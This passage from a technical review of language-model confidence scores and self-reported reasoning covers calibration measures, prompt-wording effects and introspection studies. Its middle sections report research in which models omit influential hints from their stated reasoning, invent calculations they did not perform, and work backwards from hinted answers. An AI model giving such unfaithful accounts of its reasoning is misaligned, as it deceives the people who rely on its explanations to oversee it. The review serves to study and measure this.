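$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}10d\,P(\text{tens digit}=d)+\sum_{d=0}^{9}d\,P(\text{units digit}=d)$$

Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The score is 87 + 4 = 91, even though the model wrote 95. Another stated confidence of 95 with different digit probabilities gets a different score, so the two are no longer tied. Across four datasets, the number of distinct values rose from at most 12 to at least 630. On the film reviews, reaching 98% accuracy with this score required rejecting only 28.1% of answers.

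Rejecting some tied answers at random would be a simpler way to get a similar result in this case. The published percentages imply that about 140 answers were tied at the value between the two cut-offs, and that 95% of them were right. Rejecting about 24 of these at random would be expected to reach 98% accuracy with about 26% of all answers rejected. Random rejection is hard to justify to the person whose question it affects, but the comparison suggests that most of the improvement on the film reviews comes from having more cut-offs to choose from, not from better information about which answers are wrong. The small rise in average AUROC over the four datasets, from 0.661 to 0.670, also supports this.

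The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. As written, the formula covers two-digit numbers but not 100, the value Gemini 3.1 Pro gave most often.

Ties can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often compare methods by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Many join the points on this curve with straight lines, which assumes cut-offs the method does not have. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that agreement among four sampled answers ranked first of five confidence measures when the points were joined with straight lines, but last when they were joined with steps.

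### What a yes-or-no indicator loses

Splitting answers at a cut-off hides the differences within each group. In the example, "above 0.9" combines sets of answers with 74% and 55% accuracy in the low-confidence group, while "at least 0.9" combines sets with 84% and 74% accuracy in the high-confidence group. The AUROC is 0.649 with all three confidence values, 0.613 with "above 0.9" and 0.607 with "at least 0.9".

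The loss matters most when a researcher uses the indicator to measure how strongly confidence predicts good answers. With "above 0.9", high-confidence answers are right 84% of the time and the others 67%, a difference of 17 percentage points. With "at least 0.9", the figures are 80% and 55%, a difference of 25 points. The second cut-off makes the apparent effect of high confidence almost 50% larger for the same answers. The regressions on economic choices used an indicator of this kind, so their estimates for high confidence might have been noticeably different with "at least 0.9" instead of "above 0.9". Entering each common confidence value separately would avoid the problem.

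A developer eventually needs a yes-or-no decision about each answer, but can keep the original confidence number and apply the cut-off last. If the penalty for an error later rises from 1 point to 3, the developer can then choose a stricter cut-off, which wouldn't be possible with only a stored "high" or "low". The stated reasoning type has the same limitation from the start, because the label "analytical" doesn't indicate how analytical the reasoning was.

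## Tests of whether the stated reasoning type is accurate

To check whether a model has labeled its reasoning accurately, a researcher has to know how the model reached its answer, which is much harder to establish than whether the answer is right. Bini and colleagues found that the analytical label was associated with more rational choices, but they did not test whether the label was accurate. Most of the relevant evidence is indirect because it concerns other kinds of self-description, such as a model's account of how it did a sum or its rating of its own impulsiveness.

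### The label, the written reasoning and the computation

The label is separate from the written reasoning and from the computation, which is the arithmetic inside the network that makes one answer more probable than another. Reasoning written before the answer becomes part of the input to that computation and can change the answer, but an explanation or label written afterwards cannot.

The best-known mismatch between a model's stated and actual reasoning comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Researchers traced which parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity contributed to its answer when it added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding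 the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing them.

The model's answer was right even though its description of its reasoning was wrong, so an inaccurate self-description does not necessarily mean a bad answer. It is also unclear which label would have been accurate. The school method is clearly analysis. Combining a rough estimate with a remembered digit sounds more like intuition, but people who use the school method also remember that 6 + 9 is 15.

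Written reasoning can also fail to support the answer that follows it. In an example from *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025), a model had to pick the option that is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model wrote out its reasoning and concluded that all four options were symptoms, including a slow heartbeat. It then chose the slow heartbeat, which was correct, with about 10 percentage points more confidence than when it answered without reasoning. The label "analytical" would describe the written reasoning well, even though the answer did not follow from it.

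Anthropic's researchers found both faithful and invented steps in Claude's mathematics. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step it had written down. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. The untraced calculation may still have happened, because the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts. But the written reasoning looks analytical in all three cases, so a label based on it could not be used to distinguish them.

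### How an inaccurate label can predict good answers

When a model states its reasoning type after choosing an answer, it can base that label on the question or the answer.

A stated reasoning type can predict correctness simply because it tracks the type of question. Suppose a test has 100 sums, of which the model gets 90 right, and 100 riddles, of which it gets 50 right. The model labels 90% of the sums and 20% of the riddles analytical, regardless of how it solved them. Of the 110 answers labelled analytical, 83% are right, compared with 54% of the 90 labelled intuitive. Yet within either type of question, the label doesn't predict whether an answer is right. If the next test has hard sums and easy riddles, the answers labelled analytical will be right less often than those labelled intuitive.

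A label based on the answer could be more useful. If a model writes "analytical" whenever its answer looks easy to defend, the label works as a second confidence rating. It could then separate good answers from bad ones to the same question, even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached them.

People also justify choices after the fact. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the choice-blindness experiments of Johansson and colleagues, in which participants chose a face, the experimenters secretly switched it for another, and participants then had to explain their choice. Many did not notice the switch and gave reasons for choosing a face they had not chosen. This result shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of access to the reasons for a choice, although, as the paper points out, it does not make every self-report equally unreliable.

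In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that some apparent self-knowledge in models can come from the question alone. They re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity. In one, the label recorded how strongly a model relied on its own knowledge when the prompt contradicted that knowledge, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. A simple classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. On one version of the task, the classifier was right 57% of the time and Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time.

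In another experiment, Singh and colleagues used labels that still came from the model's internal activity but no longer matched any obvious property of the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always guessing the most common label.

Researchers could run a similar check on the stated reasoning type by training a classifier to predict the label from the question alone. If the classifier is right nearly every time, the label provides almost no information beyond the question itself. For Bini and colleagues' data, a table of how often each model chose each label on each of the six preference questions could replace the classifier.

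### What written reasoning leaves out

Much of the evidence on written reasoning comes from experiments with planted hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models mentioned the hints that had affected their answers. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

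Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged influential hints more often than those figures would suggest, but the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models. They were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, doing so 36% of the time.

Models mention hints less often in the visible answer than in the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 wrong answers that matched a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55% of these cases, and only in the visible answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used none of these words in its 819 visible answers. This matters for the stated reasoning type because a model normally gives it in the visible answer.

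Both sets of figures are rough. Words on Young's list, such as "pattern" and "source", can appear for other reasons, and some answers would have matched the hinted option without the hint. Three ways of classifying the same cases from *Lie to Me* gave acknowledgement rates up to 13 percentage points apart. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmark questions, so the basic result does not depend on hints. Unfaithful reasoning was generally less common in reasoning models than in others, but it still occurred.

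These experiments test whether a model fails to mention something that influenced its answer, not whether it misdescribes its type of reasoning. A model that copied an answer from a leaked key and then wrote out a derivation would probably call its reasoning analytical, but none of the experiments had models label their reasoning.

### Evidence that models can describe their own decisions

Some self-reports depend on what they describe. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a report as introspective if it is accurate and the internal state or mechanism it describes helped to cause it. They don't count Gemini 1.5 Pro's description of how it wrote a poem about elephants, which included reading the poem aloud several times. They do count Gemini 1.0 Pro's correct judgment that its temperature setting was low, because the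 setting had made its replies consistent and the model based its judgment on that consistency.

A label could be accurate in the same way if the model read its own written reasoning and saw calculations in it. The stricter definition in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) excludes reports that a model infers from its earlier output. This exclusion matters to a developer, who can also read the output and gains little from a label based on it. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) used a text-analysis program to score models' written rationales from 0 to 100 for analytic thinking, based on how formal and structured the wording was. Bini and colleagues could score the brief explanations they collected with the same program and check whether the label predicts rational choices any better than the score does.

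The best evidence that models can report something less visible comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary buyers. One buyer, called Macbeth, was always choosing between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each buyer had random weights $w_i$ between −100 and 100 and chose the option with the higher score

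$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute *i*. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so common sense was no guide. The training examples never gave the weights.

The researchers estimated the weights the models were using from a new set of choices. In separate conversations, where the models could not see those choices, the researchers asked them how heavily each attribute counted. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the original models, which had not learned the buyers' preferences. After further training on accurate reports for half the buyers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation researchers have found in people is about 0.80.

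The further training also made reports more accurate for buyers whose preferences the models had never learned, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. Common sense may explain part of that accuracy, since a model can guess what a buyer such as Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal and use that guess both to choose and to report.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training the models to choose by certain weights may also have taught them to state those weights. The study also concerns what affected a choice, whereas the reasoning label describes how the model made it. A model could correctly report that ceiling height strongly affected its choice without being able to report whether it had compared the options step by step.

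In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned to make good decisions long before they could accurately report how they made them. The ability to report then appeared abruptly. A model that describes its decision process inaccurately may therefore still decide well.

More capable models may be better at this. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed more introspective awareness than the less capable models tested. One task was to detect whether researchers had altered the model's internal activity. Singh and colleagues tried a version of this task on four open-weight models and added cases in which only the prompt steered the model towards a concept. The models often reported these as internal alterations too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than observing their own activity.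 Singh and colleagues could not run the original test on the Claude models, so their result weakens the case for introspection in those models but does not rule it out.

### Ratings of impulsiveness

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) ran the closest existing experiment to a test of the stated reasoning type. They studied four states in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. One state ranges from planning to impulsive, and the others are happiness, interest and focus.

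For each state, the researchers built a probe, which measures how far a model's internal activity lies along one direction. They found the direction for impulsiveness by comparing replies from a model told to be impulsive with replies from a model told to plan. Each model then had 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, the researchers asked it to rate its state from 0 to 9, and they compared the rating with the probe's readings before and after the question.

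The ratings hardly reflected the model's state before the question. Even in the combinations of model and state where ratings had a significant positive link to the reading taken before the question, that reading explained only 2% of the variation in ratings. The reading taken after the question explained 13.6% in the combinations where it had such a link. The question shifted the reading by about three standard deviations, and so did an unrelated question about the length of the last reply. Impulsiveness was the only state for which the rating and the earlier reading both rose over a conversation, but only happiness showed a consistent link between the two from turn to turn.

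When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity along the direction for a state, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But the rating matched its own probe better than the probes for the other three states in only 9 of the 32. Larger models' ratings were no more closely linked to the earlier state and no more specific in this way.

If asking for a reasoning label has the same effect, the label will describe a state that the request helped create. In Bini and colleagues' template, the request comes before the choice, so it might also affect the choice. The rating experiment is only indirect evidence about reasoning labels, because it used fairly small models that did not reason before giving a rating, and its probe measured an impulsive manner across a whole reply rather than how a model reached a particular answer.

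### Whether deliberate reasoning gives better answers

An accurate label would be useful only if analytical answers were better than intuitive ones. Researchers can study this by making models reason in a particular way, without asking them for a label.

*Reasoning on a Spectrum* describes 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive and a deliberate answer of about the same length. The intuitive answers used mental shortcuts, such as judging a diet effective because celebrities follow it. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to prefer one kind of answer or the other. The models trained to prefer deliberate answers did better at arithmetic and symbolic puzzles, while those trained to prefer intuitive answers did better on commonsense questions. If the same pattern holds among a single model's answers, those accurately labelled analytical would be more likely than intuitive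 ones to be correct on arithmetic questions, and slightly less likely on commonsense questions.

Deliberation can also reduce one bias while increasing another. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had agents that operate a computer screen make 3,600 shopping trips in a simulated online grocery store. The agents were built on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers treated no reasoning as similar to System 1 and high reasoning as similar to System 2, and checked that the high setting improved performance on a standard System 2 task. On some trips the store preselected a product, and on others it used social influence to promote one. With high reasoning, the agents were less affected by preselection, mainly in the larger models, but more affected by social influence, mainly in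 the smaller ones. An agent that accurately called its choice analytical might therefore be more open to social influence than one that called it intuitive.

Evidence from people is also mixed. André Mata, Mário Ferreira and Steven Sherman reported in 2013 that people who reason deliberately judge their own performance better than people who rely on intuition, so the analytical label could be informative. But people who reason accurately often reach sound answers intuitively. Psychologists study this by collecting two responses to each question. In the survey for *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, 60 people answered 27 questions while solving a distracting puzzle, then answered them again in a phase meant to allow reflection. If someone's first answer is already correct, deliberation didn't produce it. Fu and colleagues also cite research on medical exams in which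 quick, non-analytical reasoning led to the correct answer more effectively than analysis did.

### Why reasoning can make confidence better or worse

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether reasoning makes a model's confidence more or less trustworthy. Fu and colleagues gave seven ordinary models more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions, asking for either just a letter or step-by-step reasoning followed by a letter. Token confidence, here the probability of the chosen letter, rose with reasoning in all seven models, and it rose more for wrong answers than for right ones.

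ECE got worse in five of the seven models, rising from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B, and improved slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. On questions where a model chose the same letter in both conditions, ECE got worse in all seven, so the improvement in the two GPT models came from questions where their answers changed.

A likely reason is that the model computes the probability of its letter after reading its own argument. If *q* is the question, *r* the reasoning and *a* the answer, the overall chance that a reasoned reply ends in *a* is

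$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,r)$$

but a single reply gives only $P(a\mid q,r)$ for the reasoning it happens to contain. Suppose a model would argue for option B in 60% of its replies and for option C in the rest, and always gives 0.99 to the option it has argued for. Every reply then shows 0.99 confidence, although the model would choose B only about 60% of the time.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, studied stated confidence instead. They compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning models did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.084 and 0.675 for its counterpart. The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical on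 all six datasets, probably because of a copying error. Leaving out either model changes the count to 27 of 30.

The two studies measured different signals, but the kind of model and the kind of reasoning probably matter too. Yoon and colleagues stopped models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer and their confidence in it. The reasoning models' confidence became more accurate as they reasoned further. On one set of factual questions, the ordinary models' Brier scores were best before any reasoning, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' result for such models.

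Considering alternatives and going back over earlier steps seems to make a model's confidence more accurate. When the researchers cut those parts from one reasoning model's text and kept only the argument for its final answer, ECE on trivia questions rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning (0.150). Showing the ordinary model GLM-4 three examples of this slower style reduced its ECE from 0.150 to 0.029 and raised its AUROC from 0.631 to 0.796. A one-sided argument in numbered steps and a real comparison of alternatives would both count as analytical, but only the comparison seems to make confidence more accurate.

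Longer reasoning does not always improve calibration, even in reasoning models. Yoon and colleagues tried to prolong the reasoning by adding the word "Wait", but this did not reliably improve calibration. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence about climate statements rose from 6% to 21% as its reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens. The model was predicting how confident human experts were in each statement, so the result may not apply to a model's confidence in its own answers. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) hypothesizes that longer reasoning becomes more consistent with itself, which leads the model to state higher confidence.

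### A direct test of the label

A direct test would vary how a model reaches an answer and check whether its stated reasoning type changes too. The questions should be new, because a model may remember the answers to famous puzzles. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, intuition suggests that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. A model that has read this puzzle many times can answer correctly from memory and then supply the textbook derivation.

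In the simplest version of the test, researchers ask the model each question twice, once with reasoning off and once with it set high, and have it label its reasoning type at the end of each reply. Suppose the model chooses "analytical" for 190 of 200 answers with reasoning and 170 of 200 without. The label is correct for 95% of the answers with reasoning, but its AUROC for detecting reasoning is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.85) = 0.55, barely better than chance.

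Even if a model's label changes with the setting, the model might be inferring it from its own written reasoning. To check this, a researcher can give the same text to another model and ask it for a label. If the second model's labels are just as accurate, the first model's labels add no information beyond the text.

Two further changes would help identify what the label depends on. The researcher could replace the model's answer with a different one before the model writes the label, as in the choice-blindness experiments. With an open-weight model, the researcher could alter the model's internal activity while it writes the answer but not while it writes the label, and keep only the cases where the answer's text stays the same. Alterations of the same strength in random directions would serve as a control.

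| What the label follows | Reasoning turned on | Answer replaced | Internal activity altered, same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | No change | No change | No change |
| The answer | Changes only if the answer does | Changes | No change |
| The written reasoning | Changes | No change | No change |
| The computation | Changes | No change | Changes |

The researcher would then check whether the label predicts correct or rational answers when the question and reasoning setting are held fixed. If a label passed only this check, it would be useful for filtering answers but would not accurately describe the model's reasoning.

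No published study appears to have run this test on the intuitive and analytical labels. Most of the test needs only ordinary access to a model with an adjustable reasoning setting.

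## Experiments that change how confidence is asked for

Developers can ask a model for its confidence in different words, such as by asking for the probability that its answer is correct or by asking how certain it is. If stated confidence reflects something about the answer, these requests should get similar replies. Experiments that test this have led to very different conclusions, partly because they measure different kinds of similarity.

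### What can survive a new wording

Rewording the confidence prompt can preserve the level of the confidence scores, their order, or how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers four questions, gets the first two right, and then rates its confidence in those same four answers under five prompts.

| Prompt | Answer 1 (right) | Answer 2 (right) | Answer 3 (wrong) | Answer 4 (wrong) | Average | Rank correlation with A | AUROC |
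|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 1 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

Prompt B lowers every score but keeps the order, so AUROC is still 1. A developer who set a cut-off of 0.9 under prompt A would keep both right answers, but would keep nothing after switching to prompt B. Prompt C gives the same average score as prompt A but scrambles the order. The same cut-off still keeps two answers, but one of them is wrong, and AUROC is no better than chance.

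Prompts D and E show that agreement between scores is a poor substitute for checking correctness. Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. Prompt E's scores correlate more strongly with A's than D's do (0.8 against 0.6), but E's scores rank one wrong answer above a right one, and D's do not. Only a rank correlation of 1 guarantees the same AUROC.

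Kim and Kang point out that studies which change the prompt usually also change the answer being scored, so a difference in AUROC may only mean that the model got different questions right. A cleaner design keeps the answer fixed and asks for confidence separately. Kumaran did this when comparing labels with numbers, requesting the number in a separate call after the model had answered.

### How far the level moves

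In January 2026, Xia and colleagues proposed three measures of how confidence responds to changes in language. They tested 10 ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence, on 11 models and four sets of factual questions. One model was GPT-4o, whose size is not public, and the others had 7 to 123 billion parameters.

Their measure of robustness covers changes to the prompt. If $c_{im}$ is the confidence for question *i* under prompt *m*, then

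$$\text{robustness}=1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\operatorname{SD}_{m\in I_i}(c_{im})$$

where SD is the standard deviation and $I_i$ contains only the prompts that produced an answer with the same meaning as the answer to a default prompt. Stability uses the same formula for a single prompt. The researchers sample ten answers to each question, take the largest group $G_i$ of answers with the same meaning, and measure how much confidence varies within it.

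Sensitivity asks whether confidence changes when the meaning does. If $H_i$ is the smallest group of answers with the same meaning, and *D* is the average absolute difference in confidence between an answer from one group and an answer from another,

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|D(G_i,H_i)-D(G_i,G_i)\bigr|$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, the stated confidence scores for one answer had an average standard deviation of 0.014 when the researchers reworded the instruction to answer and 0.087 when they reworded the request for confidence. The robustness figures, 0.986 and 0.913, are one minus these standard deviations, not correlations.

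The robustness score of 0.986 is weak evidence that wording has little effect on stated confidence. The model answered first, then gave its confidence in reply to a follow-up request that was always worded the same way. Changing "answer the question" to "provide an answer" therefore left nearly the same text before the model when it stated its confidence. The score is also an average, so it can be high even if confidence varies widely on some questions. Asked which element has the symbol Ti, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers under all ten prompts, but it stated 100% confidence five times and 0% five times. If confidence varied that much on 3% of questions and not at all on the rest, robustness would still be 0.985.

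The measure also leaves out cases where the rewording changed the answer. On PopQA, only 64% of prompts gave an answer equivalent to the default prompt's, compared with 88% on TriviaQA. If only the default prompt remains for a question, the standard deviation is zero and the question counts as perfectly robust.

The 0.913 comes from seven requests that differ more. Three use different numerical scales, two replace "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two offer 13 phrases, as a plain list or with letters. Xia and colleagues converted the phrases into numbers, with "Almost certain" counting as 0.95. A model that chose the top of every scale would therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.02 even if its confidence never changed. If it said 100% under the numerical requests and "Highly likely" (0.9) under the other two, the standard deviation would be about 0.045, roughly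 half of the measured 0.087. Some of the instability may therefore come from the conversion. Stated confidence also correlated more strongly among the five numerical requests than between those and the two phrase requests. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent, particularly when they had to choose a lettered phrase.

The shift of 0.087 can be compared with how much confidence ratings vary when the same prompt is repeated. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) reports the standard deviation of repeated ratings for each question. The average ranged from 0.021 for Claude on a broad multiple-choice test to 0.127 for Claude on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Xia and colleagues had each model pick its most probable token, which removes most of this randomness, so their 0.087 probably reflects the prompts. But a developer who samples replies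 in the usual way may see ratings change as much when repeating a prompt as when changing it.

Robustness can also be high when the ranking of answers by confidence is completely lost from one prompt to another. Suppose a model states a confidence of either 0.94 or 0.96 at random for each answer under every prompt. Its robustness is about 0.99, but its confidence scores under any two prompts are uncorrelated.

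### Whether confidence responds to the answer

Xia and colleagues also measured sensitivity, because a score that never changes is perfectly robust but useless. Stated confidence had very low sensitivity, from 0.03 to 0.08 across the four sets of questions. The method of Kadavath and colleagues, which reads the probability a model gives to the word "True", had a sensitivity between 0.18 and 0.28. Stated confidence differed by 0.089 when the two groups of answers differed in correctness, and by 0.084 when they did not.

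Even a high sensitivity score would not show that confidence moves in the right direction, because the formula takes absolute values. In one example from the paper, the question was which type of lens is thicker at its edges. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave 100% confidence to the wrong answer, "convex", and 0% to the right one, "concave". It scored a perfect 1 on both stability and sensitivity.

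Kim and Kang tested the direction by giving five open models an answer and asking only for the probability that it was correct. On average, the models gave the right answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The right answer received more confidence in 32% of pairs, the same in 46%, and less in 22%. Counting ties as half, that is an AUROC of 0.55 between answers to the same question, compared with an average of 0.70 for the models' own answers across whole datasets.

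The form of an answer affected the models' confidence more than whether it was correct. TriviaQA lists several acceptable versions of each answer, and the models gave the reference version 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative listed, although both were correct. The reference version was usually closer to what the models would have written themselves. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it also gave its own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. A developer who uses a model to check answers from elsewhere could easily take higher confidence as a judgement about accuracy when it reflects a preference for familiar wording.

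A confidence score can also look informative across a whole dataset even if it doesn't depend on the answer. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, the score depended only on the question's difficulty. Each question had a difficulty *d* drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each answer was right with probability $s=1-d$, and the confidence score was *s*.

Right answers come mostly from easy questions and wrong ones mostly from hard questions. The scores of right answers therefore have density 2*s*, and a share $2s-s^2$ of wrong answers score below any given *s*. The chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one is

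$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1 2s\,(2s-s^2)\,ds=\frac43-\frac12=\frac56\approx0.83$$

The score is also perfectly calibrated on average, and its Brier score of 0.17 is better than the 0.25 from always stating 0.5. But it gives the same value to any two answers to the same question, so its AUROC within a question is 0.5.

Such a score would stay the same under almost any rewording, because the question does not change. In the same study, real stated confidence did much worse than the simulated score, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.66, since models do not know exactly how hard each question is. Together with the 0.55 from Kim and Kang, the simulation suggests that much of the information in stated confidence is about how hard the question is, though it does not prove that models judge only difficulty. This information can help a developer decide which questions to send to a person, but it helps little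 in choosing between candidate answers to one question.

### Why two tests of agreement disagree

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, studied when models search the web and included a small test of two ways to word the request for confidence. One prompt asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer, and the other asked it to accompany the answer with a confidence score, both between 0 and 1. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and its current version describes experiments from August 2026. In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues compared three formats that differ far more: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. Before running the test, they set 0.60 as the lowest correlation that would count as agreement.

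| | Kale | Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Five Qwen2.5 models, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters |
| Change | Two phrasings of one request | Three response formats |
| Questions | 100 factual | 3,000 per model, half factual and half mathematical |
| Measure | Ordinary (Pearson) correlation | Rank correlation |
| Result | 0.84 to 0.88 | Number and label 0.126; label and pass 0.247; number and pass −0.069 |

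The formats probably explain a good part of the difference. Kale's two requests are close to synonyms and use the same scale, so a correlation of 0.84 is not especially high. About 30% of the variation in one set of scores does not appear in the other. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.77 to 0.89.

The formats in the October study also limited how high the correlations could be. Of the 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or above, so their order depended largely on small differences, such as 90 versus 95. An answer-or-pass choice has only two values, so if a model passes on a share *p* of questions, the rank correlation between its choices and a score with no ties is at most $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. At a pass rate of 27%, this limit is about 0.77, even for a perfectly consistent model.

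These limits make 0.60 hard to reach, but they don't explain a correlation of −0.069. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and passing earned nothing, so answering gained points on average whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. A model that acts on its stated confidence should therefore answer every question for which it had stated 90% or more. The models passed on 26.8% of those questions.

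The models differ as much as the formats do. The results of Xia and colleagues suggest that small models are less consistent, but all their models had at least 7 billion parameters, while three of the five in the October study were smaller. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) searched a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for the internal components behind inflated confidence, then repeated the search with three rewordings of the request. Three or four of the top five components stayed in the top five, and six to eight of the top ten stayed in the top ten. The model seems to use many of the same components for each wording, which makes it less likely that small size alone would bring the correlation down to 0.126.

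The effect of the task is harder to assess. Kale used only short factual questions, while half of the October questions involved mathematics, but the published correlations pool all the questions and models. No published study appears to have tried the three formats on a frontier model or Kale's two phrasings on the small Qwen models. Without such tests, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the format, the model or the task. For a developer, the two results are still reasonably compatible. A small edit to the request will probably preserve most of the confidence ranking in a strong model, while a change of format may preserve almost none of it in a weak one.

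Neither result shows that confidence remained useful. Kale also measured calibration for one of the wordings and found that letting the models search the web raised ECE from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Confidence now matched accuracy much less closely, yet the correlation between wordings fell by only 0.01 for GPT-5 and 0.02 for Claude.

### Tests that check correctness under each version

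*I-CALM* provides the most direct evidence on whether rewording a prompt changes calibration. It asked GPT-4o mini more than 14,000 factual questions from PopQA under four paraphrases of one prompt. The Brier score stayed between 0.33 and 0.35, and ECE barely changed. Four numerical formats, including 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, gave Brier scores of 0.34 to 0.36 and ECEs of 0.38 to 0.41.

Overconfidence was the main thing that persisted across prompts. The model got about 38% of the questions right, so always stating 0.38 would have given it a Brier score of 0.24. Every version of the prompt did much worse. The experiment did not compare the confidence scores for individual answers across prompts, so it does not show whether the model ranked its answers in the same order each time. Brier scores cannot show this either, since prompts A and D in the four-answer example have identical Brier scores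 but a rank correlation of only 0.6.

The same researchers tried five paraphrases per subject on 7,870 multiple-choice questions in nine subjects, and again found little change. They asked each of these questions ten times and took the median confidence, which removes much of the random variation that a developer who asks once would see.

The model may also return no usable confidence score. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tested eight models that judge other models' answers, using three wordings of the same request. After recalibration, Brier scores differed between wordings by no more than 0.03 on average, but the share of requests that produced no score ranged from 1.8% to 10.7%. If a system treats a missing score as low confidence, rewording the request without changing its meaning could raise the share of answers sent to a human reviewer by nearly 9 percentage points.

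*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in nearly all settings, confidence was better calibrated and predicted correctness better when it was requested after the model answered rather than before. The gains were usually modest but were largest in mathematics, probably because working through a problem reveals difficulties that are not obvious from the question. This favours templates like the one in the study of economic choices, which puts confidence after the choice.

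Examples in the prompt can also distort the scores. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), showing a model several examples with the same confidence value made its stated values cluster, and very high example values raised its scores. Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks all raised stated confidence while weakening its link with token confidence. Telling the model to base its stated confidence on its internal probabilities brought no significant improvement. Asking for confidence did not affect accuracy.

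The table separates tests of correctness from tests of agreement.

| Study | What changed | Compared scores with each other | Compared correctness across versions |
|---|---|---|---|
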